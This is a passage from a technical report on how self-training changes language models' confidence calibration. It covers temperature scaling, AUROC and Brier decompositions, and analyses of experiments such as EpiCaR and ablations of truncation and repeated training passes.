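A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the change in the gap without assuming a particular distribution. The developer draws 600 questions at random from the 600, with replacement, and keeps both versions' results for every question drawn. The developer then recomputes the change in the gap and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed changes form the interval.

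In the example that opened the report, accuracy also rose, from 60% to 65%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 18 points. With the changes in answers above and a standard deviation of 15 points in the per-question rise in confidence, the interval for the gap's growth would run from about 15 to 21 points. With 68 questions, it would run from about 9 to 27. If an interval includes zero, the test was too small to show whether the gap grew or shrank, as in the Qwen tool-use comparisons.

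When the developer draws several responses per question, the bootstrap should resample questions and keep all of a question's responses together. Eight attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 provide less information than one attempt at each of 240 problems. If the model always succeeds on some problems and always fails on the others, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on new problems, and an accuracy of 42.5% has a standard error of nine points.

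The same resampling works for AUROC, but it needs care with ECE, because it adds more chance variation to the bins and pushes the bootstrap values even higher. None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. A run with another random seed might change confidence by a different amount, so a claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs several runs.

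## Separating a general rise in confidence from a loss of discrimination

Two self-trained models can have the same accuracy and ECE and still need different repairs. One may be too confident on every question but give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Rescaling its probabilities fixes the overconfidence. The other may give every answer the same high confidence. Rescaling can lower that confidence, but users still won't know which answers to check. The developer therefore has to measure the overall level of confidence separately from discrimination.

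A confidence score can be good at discrimination but worse at calibration. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one score was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones on trivia questions (AUROC 0.841) but was less well calibrated in some tests.

### Temperature scaling

A model gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $c_k$. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

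$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{c_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j c_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the answers to a question, so accuracy stays the same. The right-hand form uses only recorded probabilities, so the developer doesn't need the logits or another run of the model. If self-training squared a model's answer probabilities, a temperature of 2 undoes the change exactly.

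To choose $T$, the developer minimises log loss on labelled held-out questions. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive the slope of the loss. With $\beta = 1/T$, and with $L_\beta$ and $H_\beta$ for the log loss and average entropy of the rescaled probabilities, it is

$$\frac{dL_\beta}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,(L_\beta - H_\beta)$$

At the best temperature, log loss therefore equals entropy. If log loss is above entropy, the temperature is too low. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so a simple search finds the minimum. But if the model gets every fitting question right, the best temperature is zero and every confidence becomes 100%. A perfect score on a small set may be luck, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing temperatures below 1.

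The temperature search range also has to be wide enough. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) searches from 0.25 to 4 and widens the range to 0.05–10 if the best value lies at an endpoint. Even the wider range would have been too narrow for Qwen3-1.7B, for which Sumit and colleagues found a calibration temperature of about 10.5 before any self-training.

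Fitting a single temperature is often enough to correct a model's calibration. For an image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues used one to cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for this classifier, raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the validation set.

### AUROC and average precision

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

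$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} > \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat{p}_{\text{right}} = \hat{p}_{\text{wrong}})$$

It is 1 if every right answer has more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness.

Average precision gives more weight to the most confident answers. The developer sorts the answers by confidence, highest first. At each right answer, the developer computes the share of answers so far that are right, then averages these shares over all $R$ right answers:

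$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \frac{\text{right answers ranked at or above } i}{\text{all answers ranked at or above } i}$$

If a model ranks ten answers from most to least confident and eight are right, AUROC can stay the same while average precision changes. With the two mistakes in fifth and sixth place, AUROC is 0.5 and average precision is 0.88. With the mistakes in first and last place, AUROC is still 0.5, but average precision drops to 0.77. The difference matters when a program accepts only the most confident answers.

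Average precision also depends on accuracy, because a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the model's accuracy. If accuracy goes from 60% to 70%, average precision can rise by ten points without any improvement in the ranking.

AUROC is also hard to compare when the two versions make different mistakes. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov et al., 2020) argues that AUROC is not directly comparable between models, because each model's errors define a different ranking problem. Suppose a model gives 70 answers with high confidence, 60 of them right, and 30 with low confidence, all wrong. Its AUROC is 0.875. Training then corrects 20 of the low-confidence answers and moves them to high confidence. AUROC falls to 0.75, although no answer got worse and the accuracy of high-confidence answers rose from 86% to 89%.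 The developer can avoid this problem by also computing AUROC on the questions to which both versions give the same answer.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - r_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it confidence $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest only when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper, but ECE is not, because it can be zero for a model that gives every answer the same confidence, if that confidence equals the model's overall accuracy.

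To split the Brier score into parts, we group the answers by confidence. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the answers, with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $A$ be the overall accuracy. The formula for the expected score applies within each group, with $a_k$ in place of $q$, so

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1 - a_k)$$

The last sum equals $A - \sum_k w_k a_k^2$. Since $\sum_k w_k (a_k - A)^2 = \sum_k w_k a_k^2 - A^2$, we can rewrite the score as

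$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - A)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. In weather forecasting it is the same for every forecaster, because the forecast does not affect the weather. Self-training, however, changes which of the model's answers are right, and so changes uncertainty. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the Brier score can improve by 0.08 without any change in reliability or resolution.

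*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in this way. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate the parts by recalibrating. The reliability term is how much the best possible recalibration would reduce the loss. They call the remaining loss, which equals uncertainty minus resolution, refinement error, and estimate it by the loss after temperature scaling.

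### Two models with different faults

Suppose a model chooses between two answers on every question. On half the questions, it gives its top answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it gives its top answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Self-training might turn it into Model A, which doubles every logit, or Model B, which gives every top answer a confidence of 0.75. Both models keep the original top answers.

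| | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each half | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.988 and 0.692 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.1875 |
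| Log loss | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Log loss at the best temperature | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.562 |

Model B has a perfect ECE and Model A does not, but Model A has the better Brier score. A temperature of 2 fully restores Model A's calibration, and a program could then accept the half of its answers that are right 90% of the time. Rescaling can't make Model B's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because all its answers would still have the same confidence. If Model B gave every answer a confidence of 0.84, its ECE would be 0.09, the same as Model A's, and its confidence still couldn't be used to rank its answers.

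Without rescaling, Model B has a slightly better log loss, because Model A assigns 98.8% confidence to some wrong answers. At the best temperature, Model A's log loss is clearly better. Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing log loss only at each model's best temperature, since the ranking can otherwise be almost arbitrary.

### Refitting the temperature before and after training

The developer can separate the two faults in a real pair of models as follows:

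1. Run both versions on the same labelled held-out questions, and record their answer probabilities and which answers are right.
2. Split the questions into two halves at random. On one half, fit a temperature $T_0$ to the earlier version and $T_1$ to the later one.
3. On the other half, rescale each version by its own temperature, then compute log loss, the Brier score and AUROC.
4. Swap the halves and average the results. Ashukha and colleagues repeat the split five times to reduce the noise.

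If $T_1$ is higher than $T_0$, the later version needs more softening, so its overall confidence has moved towards overconfidence. If accuracy has not changed and the rescaled losses are equal, that shift explains all the damage. Sumit and colleagues found that their five rounds of self-training mostly changed the temperature. If the later version's rescaled loss is higher, either its confidence has become less informative about which answers are right, or a single temperature is not enough to calibrate it.

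*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also compares models with and without temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. To get a confidence interval, the developer can resample the questions within each half and refit both temperatures each time.

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that rescaling improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects for Qwen2.5 and Mistral models but had no clear benefit for Llama 3.1.

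### When one temperature is too simple

With two options, a temperature moves every probability towards or away from 50% but never across it. Suppose a model is right on 10% of hard problems and its self-check gives every answer a 90% probability of being right. Even an infinite temperature lowers that only to 50%, which leaves a gap of 40 points. Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept $b$ to the log-odds $z$ of the confidence:

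$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Berta and colleagues likewise note that temperature scaling needs an intercept when one outcome is much more common than the other.

An intercept also helps when a model is overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others. Suppose answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 80% of the time and answers given with 0.6 confidence are right 70% of the time. The first group needs a temperature of 1.59 and the second 0.48, so no single temperature fits both. Platt scaling fits both exactly, with slope $a = 0.30$ and intercept $b = 0.73$.

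If the pattern is more complicated, the developer can use isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases as confidence rises. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use it to draw reliability diagrams and split the Brier score without choosing bins by hand. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) warns that small changes in binning can alter a reliability diagram drastically. Isotonic regression can overfit a small dataset, however, and its flat steps assign the same confidence to answers that used to have different confidences.

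When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the options probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question, and 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on another. It is more confident on the second question, but at a temperature of 2 the top probabilities become 0.49 and 0.43, so the first ranks higher. The developer should therefore report AUROC before and after rescaling. In Sumit and colleagues' standard run the difference was small, 0.704 against 0.699.

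### Ties at near-certain confidence

Sharpening can push many confidences so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal. In Sumit and colleagues' test of Qwen3-1.7B, 283 of 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999 before self-training. When a right and a wrong answer are tied, AUROC counts them as half a correctly ranked pair, whichever answer had the higher confidence before rounding.

Confidences with log-odds of 16 and 20 both round to 1.000000 at six decimal places. If training divides the log-odds by 4, they become 0.982 and 0.993, and the tie disappears. AUROC may then rise even though the model ranks its answers as before. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by ranking answers on their exact log probabilities, which left no ties.

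More decimal places don't help if the confidences really are equal. A model may write "100%" for hundreds of answers, or all its samples may agree on hundreds of questions. These answers have infinite log-odds, so temperature scaling leaves them at 100%. Self-checks can have a milder form of the problem. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that their scores cluster near 0 and 1 in most models. The developer should report the share of tied answers alongside AUROC. Model B would score 0 instead of 0.5 on the strict pairwise ranking that Zhang and colleagues use.

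### EpiCaR and its STaR baselines

*EpiCaR*, which Yeom and colleagues released in January 2026, reports ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for models before and after self-training. They trained six models from the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for three rounds on MATH. Their STaR baseline continued training from the latest weights each round, unlike the original STaR.

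The confidence measure is a variant of P(True). The model judges its own solution, and its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The table compares each original model with its STaR version on the MATH test problems.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.525 → 0.491 | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.516 → 0.515 |
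| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.555 → 0.562 | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.315 → 0.344 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.544 → 0.570 | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.384 → 0.381 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.408 → 0.430 | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.074 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.676 → 0.765 | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.093 → 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.727 → 0.710 | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.121 → 0.117 |

Yeom and colleagues' figures don't support their general conclusion that STaR consistently harms calibration. The conference version of July 2026 still describes a substantial loss of calibration, but ECE rose for three models and fell for three, and AUROC rose for four. The Llama models barely changed, so they are a weak test of self-training. Only two models gained more than one point of accuracy, and ECE rose for one and fell for the other.

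The results on other tasks are also mixed. On GSM8K, ECE rose for two models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, AUROC fell for both models tested, but ECE after temperature scaling barely changed. Across all 14 comparisons, ECE rose in five, while AUROC rose in seven and fell in seven.

Qwen3-4B is the one clear case of harm, and it resembles Model A. After STaR, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better but was much further from its accuracy. Its Brier score rose from 0.232 to 0.283, worse than the 0.245 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 43.2%. But the square of its ECE is 0.075, and the Brier score's reliability term is at least that large, so ideal recalibration would lower the score to 0.208 or less.

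The same training improved Qwen3-4B's calibration on GSM8K, where ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The original model must have been underconfident there, because it was right on 85% of the problems and overconfidence could therefore account for at most 0.15 of its ECE. STaR probably made "yes" more likely on both sets of problems, bringing confidence closer to the model's 86% accuracy on GSM8K and further above its 43% accuracy on MATH.

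Yeom and colleagues also tested sample agreement, using 30 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. ECE again rose for three models and fell for three, but the models in each group were different. For Qwen3-4B it more than doubled, from 0.057 to 0.123, so the harm to that model does not depend on the yes-or-no question. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.077 to 0.101, although ECE had fallen when that model judged its own answers.

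The temperature-scaled figures are less informative than they look. One appendix describes choosing the temperature that minimises ECE, while another describes minimising log loss, with one temperature for each model family and dataset. If the original and self-trained versions shared a temperature, the figures do not show how much calibration error would remain with a separate temperature for each. Temperature scaling also cannot move a "yes" probability from above 50% to below it, which probably explains why ECE stayed above 0.5 for Llama-3-1B. Some of the 0.154 that remained for Qwen3-4B may therefore come from an error in the overall level of its confidence, which an intercept would remove.

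### Training on judgements of wrong answers

EpiCaR addresses this by training on the wrong solutions that STaR discards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks them. Correct solutions go into the training set, as in STaR. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes a self-evaluation example, in which the model is given the problem and the solution and must answer "yes" or "no". Yeom and colleagues shuffle both kinds of example together and train with ordinary cross-entropy.

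A correct solution without a readable final answer would get the label "no" and train the model to assign low confidence to sound reasoning. The method therefore forces the model to finish with a boxed answer. Without this step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 14.5% to 2.6%.

The remedy improved discrimination more reliably than calibration. It gave all six models a higher AUROC than STaR did on both MATH and GSM8K. It gave four of the six a lower ECE than STaR on MATH, but only two on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B was right on 89.5% of GSM8K problems but had an ECE of 0.364, so it must have been underconfident. It had learned how often to say "yes" by training on MATH, where only about half its answers were right, and this may have made its confidence too low on easier problems.

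ECE can be misleading on its own, as the MATH results for Qwen3-1.7B show. EpiCaR training raised the model's ECE from 0.101 to 0.297, but it also raised its AUROC from 0.408, which is worse than chance, to 0.637. After temperature scaling, the trained model's ECE was 0.079, almost the same as the original model's 0.074.

The training did not work as intended on the smallest model, Llama-3-1B. The model solved only 3.3% of the MATH test problems, so most of its training labels were probably "no". Yet its ECE of 0.871 means it still gave "yes" an average probability of at least 84%. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model this weak produces too few correct solutions to learn how they differ from incorrect ones.

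Better discrimination can also improve majority voting, because each vote can be weighted by the model's confidence in it. With Qwen3-8B, ten weighted votes after EpiCaR training reached 58.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 57.8% for 30 unweighted votes after STaR. Yeom and colleagues describe this as a threefold saving in computation. With ten unweighted votes, however, accuracy was already 57.4% after EpiCaR and 56.6% after STaR, so weighting EpiCaR's votes added only three correct answers. On 500 problems, differences this small could be chance.

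## Tracing excess confidence to the training recipe

When a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, the developer can look for the cause in the training recipe, meaning how the answers were sampled, which ones were kept and how often the model trained on each. Self-training doesn't have to raise confidence, because the average update is zero if a model trains once on unaltered samples of its own answers. Each difference between that baseline and the actual recipe is a possible cause.

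### Why exact self-training has no direction

Suppose the developer draws a response $y$ at temperature 1 without truncation, then takes one gradient step to make that response more probable. Averaged over all the responses the model might have produced, the gradient is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

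because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and trains on answers it samples at those rates. A step on the first answer raises that answer's log-odds in proportion to 0.1, and a step on the second lowers them in proportion to 0.9. The average change is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$, because the frequent small increases cancel the rare large decreases.

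The optimiser can upset this balance. Many developers clip gradients, which shortens the largest steps. If clipping limited every step in the example to 0.5, the average would become $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.04$, which favours the common answer. The bias is smaller when each step averages over many responses.

Random movement of the weights can also change entropy, even if the weights stay the same on average. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that sampling noise lowers expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the weights along every possible update. When a single log-odds controls the choice between two answers, this condition holds only while the top answer's probability is below about 82%. Above that, small random steps raise expected entropy.

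An experiment on ordinary text comes close to the predicted balance. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds at various sampling temperatures. Without truncation, the entropy of the word frequencies fell at low temperatures and rose at high ones, with the crossover at 0.997. But at temperature 1, the number of distinct words in samples of 13,000 words still fell by 24%, and the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by nearly half. The model had lost rare words and used the common ones more evenly. These changes have opposite effects on entropy, so it stayed nearly flat.

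### Where a recipe departs from the baseline

If the training answers follow a distribution $q$ instead of the model's own distribution $p$, the average step changes the logit of answer $k$ in proportion to

$$q_k - p_k$$

Training therefore moves the model towards $q$, and sharpens it if $q$ is sharper than $p$. The developer can find out which part of the recipe is responsible by repeating the training with one part changed.

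| Part of the recipe | What it does to the training answers | Run to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling | Removes unlikely tokens | Same recipe without truncation |
| Repeated passes | Fits the particular answers drawn more closely | One pass, with the same number of steps |
| Selection by confidence | Keeps answers the model already favours | A random selection of the same size |
| Majority vote | Gives each question a single answer | One random sample as the label |
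| Filter for correctness | Drops questions the model did not solve | One correct answer for every question |

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.95. Here it keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.833 and 0.167. On average, a training step then raises the logits of those two tokens and lowers the logit of the third. Srivastava proves that this kind of truncation always makes two draws at the same position more likely to match.

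Repeated passes matter because a small sample is less varied than the distribution it came from. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows, in a simple model of resampling, that replacing a distribution with $N$ samples from it removes on average a fraction $1/N$ of its diversity, so keeping only one answer per question removes all of it. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on every two-answer question, and training fits one sampled answer to each question perfectly. The model becomes certain of every answer but is right on only 58% of those questions. Real training usually stops well short of this, but each extra pass moves the model closer to it.

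A departure from the baseline can also improve the model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own truncated, unchecked solutions to programming problems. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. Without this training, the best sampling temperature they tried raised the one-attempt share to only 43.5%. They suggest that training removed distracting tokens where only one choice was sensible and kept real alternatives elsewhere. Some of the confidence added by truncated self-training may therefore be warranted, although they did not test calibration.

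### Five rounds from a recalibrated start

Sumit and colleagues tested these causes most directly. In each round, Qwen3-1.7B answered each of 3,000 trivia questions once, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95, and then trained on its answers for two passes. They ran the loop for five rounds with three random seeds, and tested the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence by option probability, corrected for the model's preference for particular letters.

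The original model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly, but its mean confidence was 96.3%. Almost any change that softened its probabilities would have lowered its ECE, so they recalibrated it first. They fitted a temperature to the original model on half the questions, applied the same temperature to the later model, and measured mean confidence minus accuracy on the other half. They call this difference calibration drift.

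| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

The drift was +0.049, so the model had become overconfident by about five points. ECE without recalibration rose by only 0.015, because confidence had little room to rise. AUROC barely changed, but the most confident fifth contained about eight more errors among its 120 answers. A program that accepts only the most confident answers would therefore accept more errors, even if the developer corrected the overall level of confidence.

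### Removing repetition and truncation

At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of positions, so top-p sampling always chose it there. After five rounds, that share had risen to 90%, so truncation removed more of the remaining variety as the model sharpened.

Sumit and colleagues then changed the loop one part at a time. They measured token entropy on the answers the model wrote for training.

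| Run | Entropy kept per round | Drift in points | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated (standard) | 79.5% | +4.9 | 3 |
| Two passes, untruncated | 85.6% | +2.6 | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated | 88.1% | −0.3 | 3 |
| One pass, truncated | 94.4% | −1.7 | 3 |
| One pass, untruncated | 100.3% | −7.3 | 1 |

They conclude that repetition caused most of the sharpening and truncation caused the rest. Some of the effect they attribute to repetition may come from the amount of training. The standard run makes two passes over all the answers. Making two passes over only half of them halves the number of training steps, as does making one pass over all of them. Halving the answers, with no other change, raised the share of entropy kept per round from 79.5% to 88.1%, more than half of the improvement from using a single pass. It also eliminated the overconfidence, although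 the model still trained on each answer twice.

The last row matters most for interpreting entropy. Over four rounds, token entropy went from 0.292 to 0.296 nats, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, but the model ended up underconfident by 7.3 points. A developer who monitored only entropy would have concluded that nothing had changed. Entropy was measured on written trivia answers and confidence on multiple-choice answer letters, so the two measurements came from different distributions.

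The zero-gradient argument doesn't explain the fall in confidence, because it predicts no systematic drift. Sumit and colleagues suggest that two effects compete: training on tokens the model already predicts confidently sharpens the model's predictions, while giving more weight to uncertain tokens softens them. This explanation fits all their runs, but they did not test it separately. The flat-entropy result comes from only one seed, though in the runs with three seeds the standard deviation of the drift never exceeded about two points.

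As expected, the drift was larger when the model trained on the more confident half of its answers (+4.6 points) than when it trained on a random half (−0.3 points). This too was a single run.

### Remedies that overshoot

Several remedies prevented overconfidence, but some overcorrected. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens to which the model already assigns more than 90% probability. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability across more tokens. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the more confidently the model predicts them. In the last row of the table, the dataset's reference answers replaced half of the model's own answers.

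| Remedy | Drift in points | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, recalibrated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Two untruncated samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
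| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but left the model underconfident. Reference answers made it even more underconfident. Without the initial recalibration, reference answers would have appeared to help, because they lowered the raw expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.072.

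The last column uses entropy matching. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature at which the later model's average entropy on the test questions equalled that of the recalibrated original. This method needs no new labels. For all but one of the remedies they tested, its ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on labelled questions. It also cut ECE from 0.247 to 0.057 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers.

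ECE was 0.074 for the recalibrated original and 0.090 after the standard loop. Matching left it at 0.090, and refitting the temperature on labels lowered it only to 0.089, so a change in temperature doesn't account for the rise. This makes the standard loop a weak test of the method. The rise may reflect the extra errors among the most confident answers, or chance.

Entropy matching also assumes that the model should be as uncertain as before. That was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed, but in the earlier two-answer example, where accuracy rose by 20 points, entropy matching would leave the model underconfident by the same amount. The developer still needs some labelled questions to find out whether accuracy has changed.

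These experiments compare remedies on one small model and one type of confidence. Most effects are only a few points, and Sumit and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons. They repeated the entropy-matching test, but not the full comparison of remedies, on the larger model.

### Calibration to the training answers

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy calibrates a model to its training answers. Huang and colleagues write the loss as the entropy of the training distribution $q$ plus its divergence from the model:

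$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The data determine the first term, and the second is zero when the model reproduces $q$. The model is then calibrated to the truth only if the training answers are correct as often as they would be in use, and on the same kinds of questions.

Training on majority-vote labels pushes a model toward overconfidence if the majority is sometimes wrong, because the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority answer 100% confidence. Suppose the most common answer is right on 600 of 1,000 questions. A model that fits the labels perfectly is 100% confident but only 60% accurate, so it is calibrated to the labels but overconfident by 40 percentage points against the truth.

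Filtering for correctness keeps only right answers, but it can still make a model overconfident because it drops the questions the model got wrong. Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers on every question. The developer samples one answer per question and keeps it if it is correct. As in the earlier sharpening example, 58% of the samples are correct (49% top answers and 9% second answers). The top answer therefore makes up $49/58 = 84.5\%$ of the training set, although it is right on only 70% of all questions.

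Keeping only the correct samples has the same effect as squaring a fully calibrated model's answer probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. The $k$-th answer is sampled with probability $c_k$ and is correct with probability $c_k$, so its share of the kept answers is proportional to $c_k^2$. If the model learns only how often its top answer appears in the training set, its confidence on new questions rises from 70% to 84.5%, while its accuracy stays at 70%. Two more rounds would raise its confidence to 93% and then 97%.

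More attempts per question reduce the distortion if the developer keeps only one correct answer per question. Keeping all the correct attempts would again give too much weight to easy questions. For two calibrated models, the table shows the share of training answers that match the model's top answer. The second model gives one answer a probability of 0.40 and twelve others 0.05 each.

| Training set | Model with 0.7 and 0.3 | Model with 0.40 and twelve at 0.05 |
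|---|---|---|
| One attempt, kept if correct | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Up to eight attempts, first correct answer kept | 71.2% | 66.1% |
| One correct answer for every question | 70.0% | 40.0% |

Eight attempts nearly eliminate the problem for the first model. The second model still fails on many questions where the correct answer is one of its unlikely outputs, and dropping those questions would leave it overconfident by 26 points. Training can also teach the model to solve new questions, which would justify some of that confidence, so the developer has to test it on an unfiltered set.

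### Does supervised fine-tuning restore calibration?

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning produces calibrated confidence while reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks in three ways, including DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on classification tasks, and as the probability of "yes" in a self-check on the others.

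| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning had by far the best result, but neither of the other methods made ECE worse. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. The GRPO results are consistent with that explanation, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. The starting model had already undergone reinforcement learning, which may have caused its overconfidence, but this experiment cannot show that. The only measure that clearly got worse was AUROC, which fell after DPO.

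Supervised fine-tuning worked so well because of the answers used for training. For the classification tasks, Xie and colleagues used the datasets' true labels. For mathematics and trivia, they kept the model's correct answers but also added self-check examples containing both right and wrong answers, so the model learned from accurate information about its own mistakes. On trivia without supporting documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 even though accuracy fell by 1.7 points, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. The result does not extend to fine-tuning on majority labels or on correct answers alone.

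The reward used in reinforcement learning explains part of the difference. The model earned 1 for a correct self-check and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model says "yes" with probability $c$, its expected reward is

$$cq + (1-c)(1-q)$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = 1$ when $q$ is above one half, and at $c = 0$ when $q$ is below one half. Cross-entropy on the same examples is lowest at $c = q$. The trivia results after GRPO closely follow the reward's pattern. In one tenth of the answers, 44% were right and the average probability of "yes" was 1%. In the next tenth, 67% were right and the average probability was 96%.

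The fault lies in this reward rather than in reinforcement learning as such, since the reward for accurate stated confidence described earlier improved calibration.

### Training away expressions of doubt

Some training recipes remove the doubts a model writes while reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used ten markers of doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in its solutions. Without a solution in the prompt, the model used about 183 markers per response. With a full solution in the prompt, it used about nine, and its responses were one seventh as long.

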